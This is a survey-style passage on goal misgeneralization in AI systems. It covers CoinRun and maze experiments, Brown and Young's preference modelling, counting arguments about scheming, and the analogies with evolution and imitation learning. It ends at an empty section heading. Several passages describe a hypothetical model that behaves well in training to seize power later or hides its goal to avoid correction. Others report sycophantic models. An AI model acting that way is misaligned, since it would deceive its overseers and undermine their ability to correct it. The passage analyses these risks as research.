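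Premise (3) needs more than this. It holds that a system with the wrong goal has reason to take resources and resist being switched off, even if these actions never earned it a reward in training. A system will find such actions only if it chooses what to do for the consequences, over a wide range of circumstances. The planning runner does this in a small way when it detours left, and the rule-of-thumb runner doesn't do it at all, although both "want" to go right by the same behavioural test. Internal search would be one reason to expect such flexibility, because a mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its objective in new situations as well as old ones. But Hubinger and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Even thousands of levels in which a character runs past the coin are therefore weak evidence about what it would do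 if someone tried to switch it off.

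## Experiments in which skill carries over and the goal does not

The proofs about ambiguous training show that a skilful system with the wrong goal is possible. The first evidence that training produces one came from video games. In work first released in 2021 and published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues used Procgen, a collection of games in which a program generates every level, so a player can't succeed by memorizing moves. They gave the correct reward throughout, but in each game they kept some feature of the levels constant during training and changed it afterwards.

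### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it with the coin in random reachable places. The character still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

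A character that only runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the raw score is misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a normally trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins. But a baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the trained agent's skill at staying alive could explain the difference. Langosco and colleagues estimated the accidental rate by making the coin invisible. Their agent missed the visible coin less often than this rate would predict, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the score.

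Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a growing share of the training levels. When they did this in 2% of levels, the agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares reduced the error further. Shah and colleagues found that letting the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

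The CoinRun agent's learned goal is harder to identify, since "move right" and "go to the wall at the end" both fit its behaviour. The training method uses two linked parts, an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was in view. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. If the actor had been following the critic's estimates, the character would have stopped at the wall. In all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. So the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Premise (2′), that the system learns "one of several goals", is therefore a simplification even for a network this small.

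Two other games produced similar failures. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a mouse learned to go to that corner and kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position in training didn't stop it from relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. In Keys and Chests, where only opening chests earns a reward, training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. It had learned to pursue a means to the reward for its own sake, perhaps because it came across keys more often than rewards.

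### Red lines and yellow gems

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random. They then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. If the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines, it had the wrong goal, and it is natural to say it generalized by colour rather than shape.

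Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, checked this description and found it too simple. One problem was that when the software shrank the image for the network, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. The researchers built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the levels it sees. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

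This apparent switch from colour to shape is probably still a response to colour. The network receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. It can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and nothing in training favours one over another. An agent that relies on the green grid will go towards a green object whatever its shape. In a version with black backgrounds, how strongly agents preferred green lines to red ones explained a little over half of the variation ($R^2 = 0.56$) in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line.

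Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in total. Of the 512 trained to reach a white line, again with only the seed varied, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. So a statement such as "these agents go for colour" may be true of most networks from a training procedure but not all of them. The experimenters' categories may also not match what the network responds to. A designer who listed the goals that fit the training data would probably not have included "go to whatever is bright in the green grid".

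### A guide that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected five further examples in 2022. Two involve language models, and in two others, both gridworlds, the agent's own behaviour causes the distribution shift.

| Example | Intended goal | Learned goal | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a guide | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Follow the partner | The partner takes the wrong order |
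| Monster Gridworld | Collect apples and avoid monsters | Collect apples and shields | Longer episodes, in which the monsters run out |
| Tree Gridworld | Chop trees sustainably | Chop trees as fast as possible | The agent becomes good at chopping |
| Arithmetic with Gopher | Work out a sum, asking only for what is missing | Ask something, then work it out | Nothing is missing |
| InstructGPT (doubtful) | Be helpful, truthful and harmless | Be informative, even when that is harmful | Harmful requests, perhaps rare in training |

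The guide experiment is the most important of these. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, but say it came out of earlier work at DeepMind and they didn't design it. An agent in a three-dimensional world is rewarded for visiting the next sphere in a hidden order and penalized for visiting a wrong one. During training, a guide often visits the spheres in the correct order, then drops out. The agent learns to follow the guide and remember the order. It isn't rewarded for following in itself, but its developers also trained it to predict where the guide was, which may have encouraged it to follow.

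When the researchers replaced the agent's partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed it from one penalty to the next. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its recent rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This capability failure lowered its score less, because doing nothing usually gives a score of 0 or 1, while following the new partner gives a large negative one.

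In Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and a shield destroys one monster. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so shields were usually worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, these agents had often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but they kept picking up shields when they could have been collecting apples. They still collected some apples, and Shah and colleagues place them in the middle of a range between the intended goal and the fully wrong one. The training data contained enough information to learn the intended goal, since apples earned a reward and shields never did. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

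In Tree Gridworld, an agent learns continually, with no separate test phase, in a world with up to ten trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent is bad at chopping, chopping faster is always better. Once it is good at chopping, it cuts down most of the trees and earns almost nothing for a long time, until it learns to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and never came back. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it had the wrong goal or had the right one and hadn't yet learned about scarcity. When the minimum rate is zero, the distinction makes no practical difference, because the trees are lost either way.

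The example of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, involves no rewards. The researchers showed it ten worked dialogues about expressions such as $x + y - 3$, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for the unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The fault is trivial, but it has the same form as the others, because asking a question first had been correct in all ten examples.

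InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model tuned on human ratings, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training contained few harmful requests, so it learned to give informative answers to any request, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training. If they would have rated the theft advice highly, the reward was wrong and this is misspecification. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. InstructGPT is also old, and later fine-tuning experiments give better evidence about language models.

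### Preferences that nobody trained

These early studies each changed one thing and recorded what happened. Brown and Young (2026) vary the training itself in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, the most systematic study so far of whether one can predict the learned goal from the training history.

Brown and Young trained agents in mazes of 8 by 8 cells, newly generated for each episode. An agent sees the maze as an image. It gets 1 point for reaching a goal object and loses 0.1 points for each step that doesn't reach it, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The object is a cross, plus, diamond or ring, in red, blue or black, which gives 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made 8 copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the 8 red or black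 goals. This produced 96 agents with two stages of training, for a total of 108 agents.

To test each agent, the researchers put it in mazes with two objects and counted which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or one of two new shapes. Training had never rewarded a choice between, say, a green ring and a black plus, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

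Mostly they didn't. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess ratings give each player a score, and assumed that the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

No set of scores can fit an agent that tends to choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. They got the favoured object right in 89.73% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. (This figure leaves out near-ties and is an average over a larger set of nearly 300 agents, which includes some that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.)

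The agents' choices are therefore coherent, in the sense that a ranking describes them well. This does not show that the agents plan, because a network that only steered towards the object it responded to most strongly would also have coherent preferences. The result does rule out the idea that behaviour in unfamiliar situations is mostly noise.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, attracted them least. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red. Langosco and colleagues' mouse also chose colour over shape, so neither result should be generalised to all neural networks. Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to the type of image-processing network they used.

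Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and for diamonds much more than one that had trained only on the red cross. Early learning could also prevent later learning. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent that had started with the red cross. A plausible reason is that it already approached red things, so it collected most of the reward in the second stage without learning anything about crosses. Psychologists know this effect from animal conditioning experiments and call it *blocking*.

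For premise (2′), this adds the effect of earlier training, which the maze with the red doors left out. A system enters the last stage of training with preferences already in place, so the goals that fit that stage are not equally likely to be the ones it ends up with. Two agents can get the same final training and do equally well in it, yet pursue different goals afterwards because of what they learned before.

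### Predicting a goal from its training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting preferences is called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network, which has 4.8 million parameters, with a list $w$ of just ten numbers, and simulates how training would change those ten. An object has a feature vector $\phi$, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

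$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where the matrix $S$ encodes how quickly the network learns about each feature and how far it confuses one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the chance that the agent reaches it is $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$.

To simulate a stage of training, the method moves $w$ in small steps in whatever direction raises

$$J = p + \tau h(p)$$

Here $h(p)$ is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when the agent is equally likely to reach the object or not, and $\tau$ sets how much that counts. Without this term the value would grow forever. With it, the value settles at $v = 1/\tau$. If $w_0$ is the list at the start of the stage and training continues until it settles, the result is

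$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the goal object should have and the value it already has. Training closes this gap and then stops, spreading the change over the goal object's features in proportion to how readily the network learns each one.

A small invented example shows how persistence and blocking follow from this. Suppose the network learns all features equally fast and keeps them separate ($S$ is the identity matrix), all values start at 0, and $\tau = 1$, so training stops when the goal object's value reaches 1.

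| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, the red cross is worth 0.5 at the start of the second stage, because the agent already values red. The remaining 0.5 is split equally between red and cross, so the cross ends up at 0.25, half the value it has for an agent trained only on the red cross. The diamond keeps its 0.5 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the training order changes the outcome, as it did for the real agents when the two goals shared a feature.

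In the real method, 57 numbers define $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value, and Brown and Young fit them once for all the agents. In the fitted matrix $SS^T$, which governs how much each feature gains from training, the entry for cross is 8.9, for red 4.5 and for diamond 3.5. This order matches the odd pair of agents above, where cross beats red but red beats diamond.

Brown and Young measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choices, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. Predicting that every outcome is equally likely gives an error of 0.368 on the full data, and their method gives 0.151. The lowest possible error with one score per object is 0.092, which requires fitting 7,152 numbers directly to the agents' choices.

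A harder test is to predict the results of a kind of training left out of the fitting. Fitting the 57 numbers only to agents with one stage of training gave an error of 0.185 on agents with two stages, about half the 0.378 from uniform guessing. Fitting them only to agents trained without extra objects in the maze gave an error of 0.154 on agents trained with extra objects, nearly as low as when the fitting included both kinds. A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse on the two-stage agents (0.264). A version that used both goals but not their order came fairly close to the full method (0.202), so what an agent has trained on matters a good deal more than the order.

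These "unseen kinds of training" are still similar to the ones used for fitting, with the same mazes, network and learning algorithm. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once. They argue that having many similar training histories largely substitutes for repeating each one. That is reasonable for the averages, but less convincing for the accounts of single agents, such as the one that started with a red diamond, given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about random seeds.

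### Were the environments built to fail?

One objection is that most of these researchers set out to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues took a maze game with cheese in random places and fixed the cheese in a corner. An agent trained only on a red cross cannot learn whether colour or shape matters. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they "deliberately designed" many of their examples, which therefore reveal little about how likely the failure is in practice. The remedies were also easy to apply once somebody knew what was wrong: placing the coin at random in 2% of levels, or running episodes of 100 steps instead of 25.

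The objection is weaker for CoinRun. According to Shah and colleagues, the unmodified game already puts the coin at the far right of every level. Its makers wanted varied levels that would force agents to learn general skills, and they apparently left in this one regularity unintentionally. Langosco and colleagues therefore contrived the test but not the ambiguity in training. The same is true of the agent with the bad guide, although a partner that is always wrong is hardly a typical change of circumstances.

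Defenders of the restated argument add that ordinary training data are full of regularities like this. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she would like" called for the same actions until the pandemic began. All data from a given period share countless background facts, such as the absence of a major world war, and nobody can vary them all.

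There are real cases too. One program for classifying photographs of skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals with sicker patients. Nobody planned these. (A better-known case, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, doesn't belong with them, because its makers chose the training pictures to have that effect.)

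These programs are good evidence that data not designed for an experiment are ambiguous and that training often settles on the wrong feature. They are weaker evidence for goal misgeneralization, which also requires a system to keep skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. A classifier that relies on rulers is mistaken, but whether it competently pursues rulers is mostly a matter of taste. Langosco and colleagues say that skills and goals are hard to separate in systems of this kind, which is why they chose games.

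*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that such failures are "not unlikely" because training and deployment inevitably differ. They do differ, but that isn't enough to support the conclusion, because most differences don't separate the intended goal from its proxies, and some that do will also break the system's skills.

Estimating how often goal misgeneralization occurs in ordinary training requires knowing how often a proxy goal fits the training data, how often the system then learns that proxy, and how often later situations separate it from the intended goal while leaving the system's skills intact. In most of these experiments, the researchers arranged the first and third conditions and measured only how often the system learned the proxy. That frequency changed with details as small as whether a line was red or green. Shah and colleagues suggest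 a more direct measurement, in which researchers vary features at test time that were constant in training and count what fraction cause goal misgeneralization. Neither their examples nor Brown and Young's mazes provide that count.

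## Whether the learned goal is likely to be far from the intended one

The CoinRun character that ran past its coin had learned the wrong goal, but it still went where coins usually are. The restated argument for catastrophe works only if the learned goal is further from the intended one than that, so that pursuing it skilfully would be very bad for people. Defenders have two main arguments that such a goal is likely, one based on counting the possible goals and the other on how natural selection shaped humans.

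### Counting the goals

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes the general pattern of a counting argument. If we draw from a space that holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A superintelligent system will end up with some goal from a vast space of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of those are compatible with human survival. So we should expect the system's goal to be incompatible with human survival unless training selects strongly for the compatible ones.

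Most of the dispute is about the "unless". In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel replied with an analogy to aeroplane windows. If each of 100 windows could be open or shut, there would be $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible arrangements, and only one would have every window shut. Passengers still don't worry that a window will be open in flight, because engineers don't pick the arrangement at random.

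This is a good answer to an argument that counts all possible goals. It is weaker against one that counts only the goals that fit the training data, because an engineer can see that a window is open, but training can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same actions. A closer comparison would be an aeroplane with some windows that nobody can inspect before take-off. Even then, whether those windows are usually open would depend on how the factory makes them.

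The number of goals that fit the system's behaviour in training also depends heavily on whether it might be *scheming*, that is, behaving well in training so that it can gain power later for some goal of its own. If it isn't scheming, its goal must be one that produces good behaviour in training when pursued directly, such as "reach the corner" or "follow the partner". Scheming makes almost any goal fit, because even a system that wants something bizarre has a reason to behave well until it is free to pursue it.

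Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, based his 2023 version of the argument on this difference. In what he calls the strict counting argument, a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can earn it with a very wide range of goals. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

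### A parody about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers Carlsmith with an argument of the same form. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that only memorizes its training data can do anything on new examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" memorizing networks, so training should produce one.

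They put numbers on this for a network learning to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$ pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums. The training set has 992 problems, which fix 992 answers and leave the rest free, so the number of functions that get every training problem right is

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

The share of these functions that also gets more than half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Yet real networks trained on those 992 problems generalize to new ones.

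Some networks fit their training data almost perfectly but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by adding a term to the training score that rewarded failure on held-out examples. These networks scored below 53% on the test, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%, although its path ran close to many of the parameter settings that generalize badly.

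Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every outcome gets the same probability if we have no reason to favour one. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes, and dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" would give every event a probability of 50%. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

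Like Rajcic and Søgaard, Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a determinate goal to count. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that evolution never had to settle this, because it only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. The restated argument is about unlikely situations, so the frog example is no more of a problem for it than the example of the mouse and its cheese.

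The parody refutes any argument that gives every function the same weight. It is weaker against the case for goal misgeneralization, because the unseen addition problems came from the same range as the training problems. The CoinRun agent would pass a test like that, because it fails only when the coin is moved. Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues, who found that training performance predicts test performance well even when the test data look fairly different. That evidence is more relevant, but it doesn't isolate the cases where the intended goal and a proxy would lead to different behavior.

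### Weighing instead of counting

Evan Hubinger, the mesa-optimization paper's first author, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the network settings that produce each function. Far more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one. Counting settings therefore also leads to the conclusion that networks generalize, but it might still favour unwanted goals. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, saying that counting arguments and arguments from simplicity are two versions of the same thing.

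An invented example shows what changes. Suppose that a goal takes $k$ bits to describe in whatever "language" the network's settings amount to, and that the chance of training selecting it, if it fits the data, is proportional to $2^{-k}$. If the intended goal takes $k_0$ bits and the proxies take $k_1, k_2, \dots$ bits, the odds in favour of the intended goal are

$$\frac{2^{-k_0}}{\sum_i 2^{-k_i}}$$

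Suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits and there are 1,000 proxies of 25 bits each. The odds are still $2^{15}/1{,}000$, or about 33 to 1, in favour of the intended goal. If instead the intended goal takes 20 bits and there is only one proxy, of 15 bits, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the proxy.

So the answer depends on how the possible goals are weighted, and we can learn little from counting them until we know the weights. A commenter on the essay asked what counting adds once goals are weighted by simplicity. A defender replied that the unwanted generalizations still far outweighed the wanted ones on every reasonable weighting he had tried. He may be right, but he showed no such calculation for a real network. Hubinger said he would be happy to run the count over actual network settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. Brown and Young came closest to measuring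 a set of weights, for crosses and colours in a maze.

Byrnes also narrowed the dispute considerably by conceding that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of catastrophe if scheming is ruled out for other reasons. The list of bad goals is so long because a scheming system might act well in training whatever its goal.

Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. Because there seem to be "lots of ways" for a system to end up scheming and still earn high reward, he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight until somebody explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope answer that many researchers once had the same intuition about overfitting, and the evidence contradicted it. A critic of their essay objected that overfitting went away only after people worked hard on methods to prevent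 it, and that nobody has equivalent methods for scheming yet. This objection has some force, but it doesn't explain why wider networks, which can represent more bad functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, gave what is probably the best defence of the counting argument in a 2021 exchange with Ngo. He imagined a stranger about to roll a crudely carved die with many sides, covered in odd symbols and known to be loaded. At first you think one symbol means something bad will happen. Then the stranger tells you every symbol except one is bad. You should now expect a bad result, even though the sides aren't equally likely, because you have no idea which way the die is loaded.

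Ngo replied that we aren't so ignorant, because people's long record of building things that do what they want is a reason to expect a good outcome. Kokotajlo answered that advanced AI could just as well be compared to an invasive species. He gave about even odds that the early arguments had persuaded people too strongly, and Ngo agreed that the arguments had been worth making.

Treating the learned goal as a random draw from all possible goals is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about how AI systems are made, and it was a useful reply to people who assumed that a clever machine would be kind. But the argument becomes weaker as we learn how training favors some goals over others, and researchers have now trained many networks and observed their behavior. For claims about trained systems, those results should count for more than the number of possible goals.

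### What evolution did with us

Natural selection is the one process known to have produced minds as capable as ours, and it selected for passing on genes. People like sweet food and sex, and most love their children, but they also use contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, rely on this comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine two aliens predicting what humans will care about. One expects humans to care only about reproducing, while the other correctly expects a collection of drives that merely correlated with reproducing in the past.

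In the interview, Garfinkel argued that human desires differ from the goal evolution was selecting for because our ancestors couldn't represent that goal. No early human had the concept of a gene, so no mutation could make one want more copies of their own genes. Selection could only give people desires about things they could notice, such as sweetness or a crying baby. He suggested that longer or more varied training might close the gap. On this view, contraception is too recent for selection to have adapted our desires to it. If people had had it for a hundred thousand years, those who wanted children for their own sake would have left more descendants.

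Whether this helps with AI depends on when a system first understands the intended goal. A system that understands it from the start could acquire it as readily as any proxy, but one that forms a proxy first is like humans, who learned about genes long after their drives had formed. That knowledge made little difference to us, since hardly anyone stops using contraception after learning about evolution.

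More training could still remove the proxy, but only if it includes situations where the two goals call for different actions, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Even then, an established proxy may be harder to remove, since Brown and Young's agents often kept their early preferences. A system that understood its situation might also do what the intended goal requires in order to keep its own goal, and then even varied training would not reveal the problem. Garfinkel's remedy therefore depends on developers knowing what to vary and on the system not hiding its goal.

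Other critics reject the comparison with evolution altogether. Evolution changes a genome, which lays out a brain and its sources of pleasure and pain, and the brain then learns for a lifetime without further correction from selection. Machine learning adjusts the connections in a network directly. These critics think a child's learning is a better analogy, and most children grow up with values that the people around them recognize. They are right about the mechanism, but a reward that fits several goals is just as ambiguous when the algorithm adjusts the network directly.

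The analogy with evolution is also rather poor evidence about how far a learned goal is likely to be from the intended one. Modern humans eat plenty and have a lot of children, so by the standard of copying genes, they have missed the target only slightly so far. One case with a different mechanism is enough to show that learned goals can differ from what a process selects for, but not how large the difference usually is.

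### What a system learns before it gets a goal

Large language models learn about human goals before they are trained to pursue them, whereas our ancestors were selected for reproductive fitness before they had any concept of it. To predict human writing well in pretraining, a model has to keep track of what people want, what they approve of and what they mean by a request. When developers start to reward helpful answers, the model already has something like a concept of what the user would like. In terms of the invented example, pretraining has shortened the description of a goal that might otherwise have needed a very long one. Some optimists go further and suggest that human values are a *natural abstraction*, a concept that many kinds of learner would arrive at because it summarizes so much of the data.

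This largely removes the obstacle that Garfinkel saw in human evolution, but pretraining also shortens the descriptions of many other goals. Human writing is full of flattery, ambition and people telling the boss what he wants to hear, so "say what the rater will approve of" may be about as short as "do what the user needs". Both goals get the same reward whenever the rater judges correctly.

A system can also understand a goal without pursuing it. A model that can predict what an honest adviser would write can also predict what a swindler would write, and it needs a good grasp of honesty to do either. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis covers this case. Pretraining should still make the intended goal more likely, along with every proxy that people commonly write about, and make goals that no human would think of less likely. If so, the failures of language models should look more like human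 faults than like the pursuit of an alien goal such as maximizing paperclips. Those failures would not necessarily be safe, since humans also want power.

If a model did nothing but imitate people, the case for its safety would be much stronger. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator ought to be a good one. The training target is itself safe, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain step by step how training would miss it.

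Cohen and Hutter go through six such explanations. One, from David Krueger, is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn it instead, and the best possible way might involve taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to account for all its data. A rule on which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few is more complicated. It is also false, because no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world to make sure of achieving it. A system clever enough to take over should be able to tell human behavior from optimal behavior.

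Yudkowsky objects that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. For example, if part of the network works out which emails would get a factory built, the factory still won't be built unless something sends those emails.

The hardest case is a planner inside the network that only approves a faithful imitation's output during training but plans to do something else later. Cohen and Hutter argue that this approval takes no planning ability, so training should gradually remove the planner or reuse its parts for something that improves prediction. They say the argument is not conclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

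Cohen and Hutter say their conclusion doesn't cover reinforcement learning agents and similar systems that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. They think that sufficiently competent systems of that kind could well cause extinction. A language model that gets rewards after pretraining is part imitator and part reinforcement learner, so their argument covers it only to the extent that the rewards leave the imitation intact.

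In a situation without human examples, a pure imitator has nothing to imitate and would naturally do something silly. Taking control of the world requires a long run of successful actions unlike anything a human has done, and poor imitation is unlikely to produce them. The restated argument therefore looks weak for pure imitators.

### The dispute over the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought these questions back to a wide audience. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that "you don't get what you train for". In their online supplement, they explain that an AI could steer towards something other than what it trained on because there are many ways to perform well in training. In one of their stories, a company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink ends up wanting something that delighted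 users only roughly satisfy, and a far more powerful Mink would look for a purer version of what it wants, much as people invented sweeteners.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, objects that the book's central thesis rests on an analogy with evolution and not on a theory that data could refute. The objection is partly fair. Langosco and colleagues had tested the idea that training produces unintended goals in games years earlier, but the claim that a superintelligence would have goals wholly alien to ours is much harder to test on existing systems.

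One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay used CoinRun to criticize the "many ways" argument. Astronomically many strange policies fit a training set in which 2% of levels have a displaced coin, yet the network mostly learned to fetch the coin. Language models likewise follow instructions in other languages after being tuned on English ones. If "many ways to perform well" were a good reason to expect the wrong result, neither of these should have worked. The commenter concluded only that this is a bad argument for thinking superintelligence would be unsafe, not that superintelligence would be safe.

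Another pessimist abandoned the counting argument but still holds its conclusion. On this account, outside toy cases, several solutions rarely tie for the lowest *loss* (the error score that training reduces). Real data contain many small systematic effects that nobody knows about, and these break the tie, often in favour of a goal the engineers didn't intend. For example, a system with something like human empathy might spend 0.03% of its reasoning steps wondering whether its overseers think well of it instead of doing calculus. Over ten million calculus problems, a stranger system without this distraction would score slightly better, so training would favour it. As a real example, the pessimist says that human ratings rewarded agreeableness over sincerity more than most engineers had expected, which led to a wave of sycophantic models.

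A reader asked whether this meant that varied data and enough training make bad generalization rare. The pessimist said no, because the unwanted solution scores strictly better than the wanted one. The pessimist accepts that neural networks favour simple solutions and generalize well, but holds that the simplest solution with the lowest loss often lacks the properties the engineers hoped for.

If that is right, the usual failure is misspecification, since the reward is higher for the wrong goal, and the restated argument's assumption of correct rewards was too generous. But nobody has measured how rare the ties are. The calculus example also works only if training responds to very small differences in reward. In the invented coin game, an advantage of one percentage point wasn't enough to rule out the character that only ran right, so an advantage of 0.03% might well make no difference. Sycophancy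 is a better example because the raters' preference was large.

These views predict different results when developers train a system several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then test the copies in situations far from those in training. If very many unwanted goals are about equally likely, the copies should pursue different ones, and removing one proxy should often uncover another. If the learning method favours what designers want, as Belrose and Pope expect, the copies should mostly agree with each other and with the designers, and modest variety in training should be enough to produce the intended goal. If unnoticed effects in the data determine the goal, the copies should agree with each other but not with the designers, and more training on the same data should make the mismatch worse.

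The optimists about pretraining also expect that a model which already understands the intended goal will tend to adopt it, even when the training examples fit a proxy equally well. Those who argue from the analogy with evolution expect understanding to make much less difference. Researchers can settle this by fine-tuning language models on examples that fit two goals and seeing which goal the models pursue in new situations. Experiments on small agents in mazes can't settle it, because those agents have no understanding of their designers.

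## How the values of language models carry over to new situations

The agents in the maze experiments start training with random networks, but today's AI assistants have already learned a great deal by the time they reach their last stages of training. Pretraining on text produces a *base model*, which developers then adjust in *post-training* with example conversations and rewards. Some of this training is for conduct (honesty, politeness, refusing to help with crimes), and some is for tasks such as programming. *Fine-tuning* means further training of this sort on a smaller set of data. Brown and Young studied agents with two stages of training partly because leading AI systems go through several, including some meant to shape their values. Researchers can train a language model on one narrow kind of conversation and then test how it behaves in other kinds.

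### Insecure code and its side effects

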